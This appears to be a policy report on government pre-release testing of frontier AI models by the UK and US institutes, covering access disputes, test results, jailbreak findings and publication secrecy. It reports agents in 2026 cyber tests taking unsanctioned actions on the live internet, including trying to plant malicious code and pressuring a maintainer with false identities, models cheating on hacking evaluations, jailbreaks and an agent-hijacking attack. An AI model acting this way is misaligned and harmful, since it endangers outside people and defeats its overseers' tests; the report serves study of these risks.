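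Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a testing body funded by the industry. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Governance* (2026). Thirty days should be enough for the UK institute's first two tiers and perhaps for some of the third. But 30 days is the maximum, and a developer racing a competitor has a reason to offer less.

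### Developers that withheld or delayed access

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said that the leading laboratories had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models, according to New Statesman's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* (2023). It was unclear from that wording whether access would come before release. After the Bletchley summit in November, he announced that governments and companies would test new models together before release.

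By the following spring the promise looked doubtful. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, summarised reporting by Politico that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with the UK institute before deployment. Only Google DeepMind had shared models in advance. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

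The AI Security Institute gave a more positive account in May 2024, describing "real engagement" from the leading companies. The two accounts are compatible, since the institute claimed to have tested only one model before deployment and Google DeepMind could have supplied it. But Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that the House of Commons science committee had found the institute could not get access to some developers' models. The committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused.

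*Safety first?*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also reported that three of four major developers had not given the requested access. It drew on recent press reports, probably the same ones, so it adds little independent evidence. The companies and the government apparently never published the exact terms of the Bletchley promise, so it is hard to tell who broke which terms. Access improved soon afterwards, beginning with the test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024.

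The next dispute concerned Google DeepMind, the company that had cooperated earliest. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, which wants a pause in AI development, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without any information about safety testing. On 3 April, a Google manager said the company considered the release "experimental". Six days later, Fortune reported in *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) that Google had not answered its questions about whether the British or American institute had tested the model, although Google had given the UK institute earlier Gemini models.

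Google published a six-page safety document in April and expanded it to 17 pages on the 28th. TIME reported that the longer version mentioned outside testers but did not name them. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported in August that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its safety commitments.

Google DeepMind told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK institute and with other outside experts, including Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour. It had earlier called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate", according to Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*.

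Campaigners took the TIME article as confirmation that the institute had received the model only after its public release. If they were right, Google's statement was true, but the testers got the model too late to influence the release. Google could still argue that it had kept its word, because the international commitments it signed at Seoul in 2024 call for outside evaluation only "as appropriate". The word "experimental" creates a similar ambiguity. Criminals can use a model that is free and open to anyone, whatever its developer calls it, so an agreement needs to define the event that testing must precede.

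By 2026 the British government claimed a much better record but would not give details. In January an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan declined to give "a running commentary" because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

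In July he told the Business and Trade Committee that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were all giving the UK institute access before deployment. He said it had evaluated all of their recent core models, but he did not know about the first generation. He claimed that Britain was the only country outside the United States with such access, and that it had this access because of the institute's skill, not because of any law. He did not rule out legislation, but he wanted evidence that a change would improve on a system that was already working.

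This is a fair argument, and the growth in access since 2024 supports it. But xAI and Meta were missing from his list, and MPs had trouble checking the rest. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that it had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier. The institute had finally offered a date when Parliament would be in recess.

The UK's access was also not guaranteed. The day after Narayan's evidence, the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) announced new evidence that Britain could not count on continued access to the most advanced systems. Within two months, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a prior UK test.

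### When the tests themselves go wrong

A tester who receives an AI agent has to guard against the agent's own actions as well as theft. In July 2026 the UK's AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent looks for a hidden piece of data. It ran seven models through them, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how staff later found that agents in 10 of the runs had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

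Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the person in charge to accept it, but that person refused. Some agents also used material that earlier agents had left online for them. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

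The agents did not break out of their test environment, because the institute had given them internet access to download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities, so ordinary customers could not have used the models in this configuration. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that there was no permitted way to solve the task, but some agents behaved the same way with the correct instructions.

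The institute could not tell when the agents were treating their targets as real and when they were treating them as part of a fictional exercise. The figures are also a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, but most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs were no longer independent once later agents had found earlier agents' material. The tests do show that agents can behave this way without being asked to.

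Other testers had similar trouble that summer. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed incidents on the same day as the UK institute. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes two more cases, in which models from OpenAI and Meta got into outside systems during cyber tests. So the problem is not limited to government testers, and leaving all testing to developers would not solve it.

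The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the agents as they worked. The UK institute's staff learned of it on the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The institute has since promised live monitoring that can block an action, and it will give an agent internet access only when there is a positive reason to. It is also checking its past tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

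These precautions would suit any organisation that receives hazardous AI systems. The usual safeguards for secret material are meant to keep people out. Hurel and colleagues, for example, concentrate on attacks and mistakes by people, and largely set aside misbehaviour by the model. An organisation that receives a working agent also has to stop the agent from escaping, and testers may make it more dangerous by trying to draw out its abilities. If a treaty gave such systems to many governments, each would need this kind of containment, so it would be safer to send inspectors to one well-guarded site.

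Confidentiality rules also need an exception for accidents, because a treaty inspector bound to complete secrecy could not warn those affected. Before publishing its report, the UK institute told GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, what the agents had done, and contacted others who were affected.

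## Running the tests and reporting findings to the developer

In autumn 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested two models before their release, then published a long technical report on each. These reports are probably still the best public account of what government testers do with an unreleased model, although models have improved so much since then that the scores are mainly of historical interest.

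### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. Before the release, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) tested it in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release.

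In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task and a list of tools, ran whatever command the model proposed on an isolated virtual computer, and sent back the output. This continued until the model solved the task or reached its message limit. The testers practised on a separate set of tasks first, so that they could fix most faults in their software without tuning it to the real test.

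The hacking tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. The UK institute used 47 challenges. Experts had written 32 of them privately, so their answers were less likely to be in the model's training data. The model got ten attempts at each challenge and passed if any attempt succeeded. This scoring is sensible because an attacker can usually tell when an attack has worked and can keep trying until it does.

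Sonnet solved 90% of the challenges meant for a technical person with no security background, and 36% of those meant for an apprentice with one to three years' experience. UK staff also worked through some of the failed challenges with the model. In one, it found two of the target's three weaknesses but could not exploit the crucial one, even with extra hints. Testers can learn from this how much skill a human attacker would have to add, which they could not learn from a failing score alone.

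In biology, the US institute used LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice test of practical laboratory work. With suitable software, Sonnet did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. It did about as well as the experts at reading tables, but worse on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. The UK institute withheld its own biology findings.

The safeguard results were the most worrying. When the US institute made harmful requests directly, 98% of answers got the lowest score for helpfulness. But when it used any of four jailbreaks, at least half of answers scored four or five out of five. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

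The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* argued that the results showed "significant shortcomings" in both biology and safeguards. This seems right about the safeguards, but the biology results are harder to interpret, because LAB-Bench measures skills that a vaccine researcher needs as much as a weapon-maker does, and the US institute had not tested the model's knowledge of biological weapons.

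### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. The report on it by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered biology, hacking and software development, but not safeguards. The version they received lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public one, so a safeguard test would have been of limited use anyway.

That version also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers adjusted their own software and ran the full set of tests, but problems remained, so they made further adjustments and ran everything again. Testing an early version therefore uses some of a short testing period on faults that the developer might have fixed a few weeks later.

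The US institute gave o1 the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public collection from hacking competitions. The model solved 45%, including three cryptography challenges that no comparison model could solve. Specialists from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency then read records of the attempts. They gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the models might be able to do in practice, but the published chapter on hacking doesn't include those opinions.

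The US institute also rewrote some of its multiple-choice biology questions as open-ended questions. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the list of possible answers had helped the models. But the models lost some marks for near misses, such as answering 380 when the answer key had 379.

The table gives the main scores from both reports. The upgraded Sonnet was itself one of the comparison models for o1.

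| Test | Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK hacking challenges, non-expert level (ten attempts) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK hacking challenges, apprentice level (ten attempts) | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| Cybench, US (ten attempts) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Improving small AI systems, US (100% is the best human result) | 57% | 48% or 46% | 48% | 49% |
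| Software engineering, UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning, UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Two cells each hold two numbers because the reports' summaries and detailed results disagree. Many of the differences between models are too small to mean much. For example, Sonnet's lead in improving small AI systems was not statistically significant.

Sonnet's apprentice-level score rose from 36% in the first report to 46% in the second, although the model was the same. These scores are consistent with five successes in 14 challenges and six in 13. A rule that blocked the release of any model scoring above 40% would have allowed Sonnet's release in November and blocked it in December.

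Most of the limitations the institutes listed would make the scores too low. They had little time, tried few agent designs, and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. The main risk of scores being too high was that public challenges might have been in a model's training data. The UK institute found that Sonnet did slightly worse on the institute's private challenges, which could be a sign of this, but there were too few challenges to be sure. The institutes also warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether either model was safe to release.

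The scores quickly became outdated. UK AISI estimated in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

### What the testers tell the developer

A developer may delay a release or strengthen its safeguards because of a model's score on a hacking test, but the score doesn't show engineers a specific fault to repair. Testers can therefore often keep their questions private when they report a score. When they report a jailbreak, they have to share the attack itself, their most dangerous material, so that engineers can reproduce it and repair the weakness in the safeguards.

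In its 2024 account of its methods, AISI said it wanted to explain its results well enough for the developer to act on them without revealing its full methods. It was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might affect national security. For instance, if a test question came from secret intelligence about a terrorist group, a full explanation of the result could reveal that intelligence to engineers without security clearance.

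Software companies already have a routine for receiving reports of security flaws. The finder tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes. In September 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far this routine could apply to AI safeguards, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's dated list of its publications.

The routine for reporting software flaws probably needs some changes for AI models. An engineer can often fix a conventional flaw by correcting a few lines of code, but a jailbreak exploits tendencies that training has spread through the whole model. A repair may therefore block the reported attack and miss close variants. The same attack may also work on other companies' models. If the tester tells only one company, the others stay exposed, but telling all of them gives many more people a working attack.

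### One attack on two versions of Claude

The Sonnet report has enough detail to trace one finding from its discovery to a later retest. The UK institute had used a publicly known strategy to develop a jailbreak against the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in June 2024. The institute calls this jailbreak only "Known Attack #1". On requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful questions, it made the June version comply 98.7% of the time on the first attempt.

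The testers then tried the same attack, unchanged, on the unreleased October version. It worked on 77.8% of first attempts, and on 97.8% of the requests within five attempts. Some jailbreaks make a model less intelligent, and therefore less useful to a criminal, so the testers also applied this one to difficult but harmless science questions. The model's score fell only from 60.6% to 60.1%.

A language model classified each answer by whether it complied with the request. Staff checked at least 80 of the answers marked as compliant and agreed with the classification more than 90% of the time. The US institute ran the same attack, using a separate automated grader to rate how helpful the answers were, and also found that the attack carried over to the new version.

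The US institute used a version of the new Sonnet without refusal training as its judge, because an ordinary model might have refused to grade the answers. This meant that a version of Sonnet was grading Sonnet's answers, although the institute had tuned the judge to agree with its staff on 50 examples. So the replication was not completely independent, but two teams with different scoring methods reached the same conclusion.

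The UK institute cautioned against reading the fall from 98.7% to 77.8% as an improvement in Anthropic's safeguards, because an attack tuned to one model usually works best on that model. With more time, the testers could probably have adapted the attack to the newer model. Another public attack worked better on the October version than on the June version, and a third worked much worse, so there was no clear trend.

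Anthropic received the institutes' initial findings before the release. The retest found a weakness that was still open, but the public report doesn't make clear whether Anthropic already knew about this attack, either from the initial findings or from the institute after the June release. If Anthropic did know, it is also unclear whether it tried to fix the weakness or decided not to. To settle such questions, a testing agreement would need to require a record of the date of each report, the developer's reply and the result of the retest.

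### The repairs announced in September 2025

The public learned more about repairs on 12 September 2025, when Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025).

Anthropic gave the testers early versions of its classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. It also provided versions of Claude with different levels of protection, documents on how the safeguards worked, and the classifiers' scores for each attempt. OpenAI shared early versions of its safeguards, models without refusal training, its internal policies, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. Testers could switch off individual protections to find out which one had stopped an attack.

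This access makes testing much faster. An ordinary attacker sees only that an attempt failed, but a tester who can see the classifier's score knows which attempts nearly succeeded and can improve those. A criminal without this access might therefore take much longer to find the same weakness, or never find it.

Anthropic reported that misleading text could cause an early classifier to let a harmful request through, and that some disguised requests also got past the screening. The testers also found universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many different harmful requests. In one case, Anthropic decided that blocking the particular attack was not enough, so it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attacks.

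OpenAI's main example was ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a web browser and other software for a user. The US institute had early access but carried out its attack testing on the released product. It found two security flaws and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into. The attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of the institute's report.

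OpenAI could act this fast partly because the attack depended on conventional software flaws, which engineers can correct without retraining a model. The UK institute's work on biological misuse took longer. Beginning in May 2025, the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. In response, OpenAI changed its software, its enforcement policies and the training of its monitors. The testers would attack a safeguard, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testers would try again.

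The two governments published much less. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that the institute had received "non-public tooling and safeguard details" and referred readers to the companies for the rest. NIST credited the US institute's research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements", but it also cited the companies' posts. NIST had direct knowledge, since its staff had done some of the testing. Still, nearly all of the public detail comes from the companies, which had good reason to select success stories.

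### Tests of 2026 models

By 2026, UK AISI was giving models longer and more realistic hacking tests. In April, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated cyberattacks. It later found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model that could complete one of these simulations from start to finish. Two years earlier, the institute's best comparison models had struggled with individual apprentice-level challenges.

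Testers began to examine what a model does on its own initiative, as well as what it can help someone else do. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. The scenario is plausible, because Mythos 5 had tried a similar attack on the live internet during the institute's testing in July.

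A finding like this is harder for a developer to respond to than the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Removing a tendency to exceed instructions takes more than one business day. The developer can retrain the model, limit its tools or monitor it more closely, and then the testers have to measure the behaviour again. They also need many runs, since a model that misbehaves in one run out of 20 could easily behave well in all of the first ten.

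The scores have become harder to interpret. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. If a model obtains the hidden text by a route the testers did not intend, an automatic marker may record a success that is weak evidence of the skill being tested. Someone therefore has to read the record of what the model did before reporting the score to the developer.

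The effect of computing power on scores was easy to miss in the early tests. In 2024 the US institute found that cutting Sonnet's allowance from 100 messages to 50 lowered its success rate on Cybench by less than one percentage point, which suggested that a larger allowance would not have helped much. But o1 kept solving new challenges after the other models had levelled off. By 2026 the UK institute had found that raising the limits changed even how fast models appeared to improve.

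The UK institute's work now also covers the companies' internal operations. Its alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, included a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. In July 2026 it described attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally to watch their systems. A weakness in such a monitor might never affect a customer directly, but it could let a misbehaving model go unnoticed inside the company.

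### Whether the reports make models safer

Some evidence supports the claim that confidential reporting improves safety, but most of it comes from the parties involved. The table separates what the testers published, what the developers reported, and what outsiders still cannot check.

| Case | Published by the testers | Reported by the developer | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Scores, methods and success rates of unnamed attacks | That the joint test took place | Whether the findings changed the model before release |
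| o1, 2024 | Scores and methods in three areas | That the test took place | What OpenAI did with the findings |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | A general statement that security had improved | Two flaws, repaired within one business day | Whether the repair stops variants of the attack |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Confirmation that testers had deep access | More than a dozen reports and several kinds of repair | How many weaknesses remained open |
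| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Confirmation that testers had deep access | Patches and a redesign | How much harder the new design is to defeat |

The developers' 2024 entries come from documents they issued with the models. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* acknowledged the joint test. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) stated that the government evaluations were "not included in this report".

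The ChatGPT Agent case is the strongest evidence that reports help. If OpenAI's account is right, the testers found a working attack on a product that people were already using, and the company fixed the weakness almost immediately. Publishing the attack first would have put users at risk, but it needed to stay secret only for a short time. Secrecy is harder to judge when a weakness takes months to repair, because it protects users for longer but also reduces the pressure on the developer to act.

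Fixing one weakness does not necessarily make a system much safer, because an attacker needs only one that remains. According to the UK institute's trends report, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but they were becoming harder to find in some areas. For biological misuse, the expert time needed to find one rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

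That is a large improvement, and it probably deters some attackers, though seven hours is not much for a determined group. It also doesn't show how much government testing contributed, because the companies were strengthening their safeguards for their own reasons at the same time. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated method that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The safeguards had improved but were still not reliable, and attackers may also get better tools.

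### Whether the companies needed a government

Private testers might have found many of these weaknesses without any government's help. The US institute took several of its attacks on Sonnet from the public internet and changed them little or not at all, so a competent private team could have done the same. Anthropic also had METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, assess the upgraded Sonnet. A good private security firm might have found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent if OpenAI had given it the same time and access.

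Government is harder to replace where the necessary knowledge is secret. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier that the company built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. The agency's staff know which technical questions would bring somebody closer to a weapon, and a company could not lawfully compile all that knowledge itself. Anthropic used the classifier on conversations with Claude and said that early data suggested it worked well. The NSA's specialists could have helped with the o1 test in a similar way, although the public cannot see whether they did.

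Government testers may also find ordinary flaws sooner, because companies trust them with more access or because they have no stake in the release date. Both explanations are plausible, but the success stories cannot confirm them, because they show only that a government found a flaw and a company fixed it. They don't show what would have happened without government testing.

A developer's internal records could provide better evidence. Companies that pay outsiders for reports of security flaws routinely note when a report duplicates something they already know. AI developers could do the same for government reports and publish the totals without describing the flaws. If a company already knew about ten of twelve weaknesses, the government's report added little new information, though it might still have sped up the repairs. The company would have to log its own discoveries before it saw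 the government's, or it could claim afterwards to have known everything.

A stronger test would give a private team and a government team the same model, the same access and the same two weeks, and keep them from talking to each other. If the government team finds 12 weaknesses, the private team finds 10, and six appear on both lists, then the government team has found six that the private team missed.

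The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses neither team found. Biologists count animals the same way, by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch are marked. The private team found six of the 12 weaknesses the government team found, or half. If it was just as likely to find the weaknesses the government team missed, its 10 discoveries are about half of the total, so there are about 20 in all. Together the teams found 16 different weaknesses, which leaves about four that neither found.

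The true number would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses first, which makes their lists overlap more than they would by chance. A developer could check for this by planting a few weaknesses of varying difficulty before the test and counting how many each team finds. After the repairs, a third team could attack the same safeguards without seeing the earlier reports, to test whether the developer had fixed the underlying problems or only the reported examples.

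## Deciding what the public is told

After a test, the institute and the developer both know things about the model that its future users don't, and someone has to decide how much to publish. The two institutes have handled this differently from one model to the next, and in 2026 the American government began publishing much less.

### Five forms of publication

The fullest public accounts of the testing are still the two joint reports from late 2024, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes named the models and described their methods in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests that used public questions. The memoranda are secret, so it is unclear whether the companies could ask for cuts to the reports.

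In May 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute published test results for several models without naming them. The tests covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. Leaving out the names probably protected the institute's relations with companies whose cooperation it needed, since all the models were already public and there was no unreleased product to protect. Customers learned that basic jailbreaks worked, but not on which companies' products. In the same announcement, the institute mentioned an earlier test of an unreleased model but gave no results, saying only that it would "share more in due course" about its pre-release work.

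Developers sometimes report a government's findings in the system card, a safety document they issue with a new model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by its American counterpart. Transformer treated this as a sign that the British testers were better. That may be right, but American officials might also have asked the companies not to mention their findings. A reader of the card can't tell which, because the developer chooses what goes into it.

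The UK institute has also published blog posts about individual models soon after their developers announced them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. No model had solved any challenge at that level before April 2025. The model was also the first to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Because the post gives the number of attempts, readers can calculate that the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

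Finally, the institute has published pooled results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of tests to describe how models in general were changing. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) said the aim was to improve public understanding and build trust. It also said the institute's findings feed into "day-to-day engagement" with companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, who therefore hear about them more often and in more detail than the public does.

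| Form and example | Who controls the wording | What a reader can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report: Sonnet and o1, 2024 | The institutes, perhaps after comments from the developer | Methods, and scores on public tests | Private questions, the jailbreaks, British biology findings on Sonnet |
| Results without names: UK exercise, May 2024 | The UK institute | Whether the claims fit other research | Which model did what |
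| Passage in a system card: GPT-5.6, 2026 | The developer | Which weaknesses the developer admits | Any finding the developer left out |
| Blog post: Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The UK institute | Scores, numbers of attempts, comparisons with other models | Records of the attempts, and results on other subjects |
| Pooled trends: *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025 | The UK institute | The direction and rough speed of change | Which developers are doing badly |

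### Counting the published American evaluations

On 5 May 2026 NIST said that the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. By then the institute had apparently published five reports assessing particular models. Two were the joint reports with Britain. The other three were NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* and *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, all about models from Chinese companies.

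| Report | Published | Developer's country | Models assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 19 November 2024 | United States | 1 |
| o1 | 18 December 2024 | United States | 1 |
| DeepSeek models | 30 September 2025 | China | 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | China | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | China | 1 |

"More than 40" means at least 41. If that total includes all five reports, the institute had published at most 5 of 41 evaluations, or about 12%. The reports cover seven models, so counting models instead of reports raises the maximum to about 17%.

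The true share could be much lower. NIST refers to "such evaluations" directly after describing the agreements with developers, and the Chinese companies had no agreements. If the total excludes their models, the two joint reports are the only published evaluations in it, about 5%. NIST may also have started counting only when the institute became CAISI in June 2025. The total would then also exclude the two joint reports, which date from 2024, and the institute may have published none of the evaluations it counted.

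The ceiling could be too low for two reasons. First, the count depends on finding every report, and NIST's list of the institute's news omitted the Kimi K2 evaluation as of 4 June 2026. Each missing report would raise the ceiling by about 2.4 percentage points. Second, the reports include scores for models other than their main subject, such as the results for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 in the Kimi K2 report.

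A low share does not prove that the institute hid anything alarming, because several evaluations may have covered successive versions of one model, and a quick test of an early version might not deserve a report. But the institute published reports on two American models in 2024 and then, it seems, on none for the next 16 months, even though American companies were the ones giving it early access.

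### The halt of 2026

The May announcement soon went offline. Reuters found that its address first produced an error message and later led to the institute's general website. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reported that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI.

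President Trump signed the order on 2 June. About a week later, the same article reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. The article relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who also said that testing continued internally and that some officials saw the instruction as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing.

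Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director on 26 June to ask that they let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about insecure Chinese models. He also accepted that there were real security risks and wanted the National Security Agency involved.

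Despite the halt, the institute published two assessments of Chinese models in July. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 17 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test with Britain of a Moonshot AI model, followed six days later. The government has not published the instruction. It may have covered only American models, or officials may have approved these two reports as exceptions.

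The new reports, however, left out censorship, which earlier ones had covered. When the institute tested Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, it measured how often the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. They agreed about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. The GLM-5.2 report has chapters on general ability, hacking, agent security and safeguards, but none on censorship. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained about this in a letter to the commerce secretary on 13 August. Khanna (2026) pointed out that the administration's own AI Action Plan had called for the institute to study censorship in Chinese models and publish the results "as appropriate". He also asked why officials had blocked the assessment reports and removed the May announcement, and wanted an answer by 1 September.

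There seems to have been no public answer. In late November, the newest assessment under the news heading on the institute's page was still that of GLM-5.2. The assessment of Kimi K3 is slightly newer, but NIST last updated it on 12 August. So by the end of November, the institute had apparently published no new assessment of any model, American or Chinese, for more than three months.

The institute continued to publish guidance. On 16 October, it joined the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions without being instructed to. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes practices such as restricting an agent's network access and preparing ways to shut it down quickly. In early November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management*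 (2026) announced a report on a May workshop attended by more than 400 people. The draft on measuring uplift followed on 24 November.

This guidance is useful to anyone who runs tests, but it doesn't show how any particular model did. In the October practices, the government also asked more of companies than it was asking of itself. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the last of the ten is to share incident details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

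### The unpublished testing framework

The June order also told officials to write a voluntary framework for testing models with strong hacking abilities. The framework was supposed to set the rules for government access up to 30 days before release, covering confidentiality, protection against insiders, intellectual property, and which "trusted partners" would also get early access. A White House official said on 3 August that it was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classifies the hacking benchmarks and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework. The official replied that some things may be unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

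The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions who said there was no plan to publish it. Companies that were not invited did not know what it contained, and it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* named Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would see the details. Judging by what had leaked, it said, the framework did not seem to address many of the main safety concerns.

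CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. At the end of October the government refused to give Protect Democracy any of the framework's seven pages. By late November the public had not seen the text.

Secrecy is harder to justify for this framework than for a test report. A list of confidentiality duties does not teach anyone how to attack a model. Some passages might help a thief, such as those on where the government stores models, but officials could remove them and publish the rest. A smaller developer that wants to take part needs to know what it would be agreeing to. Other governments need to see the framework to judge whether American testing is thorough enough to rely on.

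Five Democratic senators made a commercial argument for openness on 3 August. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they feared foreign and American customers would move to Chinese models if a "black-box" process in Washington could suddenly cut off access to American ones. The administration had already forced Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the senators had some reason to worry. They asked for an unclassified explanation of the policy, with a classified annex if necessary.

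### The case for secrecy

The best reason for keeping a finding secret is that an attacker could use it, as with a jailbreak that hasn't been fixed. This applies much less to scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports how often models complied with 30 malicious hacking requests in a private test, but doesn't print the requests.

The same report gives scores for American models on ExploitBench, a public test of writing attacks on a web browser's software. The institute tested the American models with their filters switched off. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, while the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Scores could also help an enemy by showing which model is worth stealing and how far ahead American companies are, but officials were willing to print these for comparison with a Chinese model. It is hard to see why a report on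 the American models themselves would have to withhold them.

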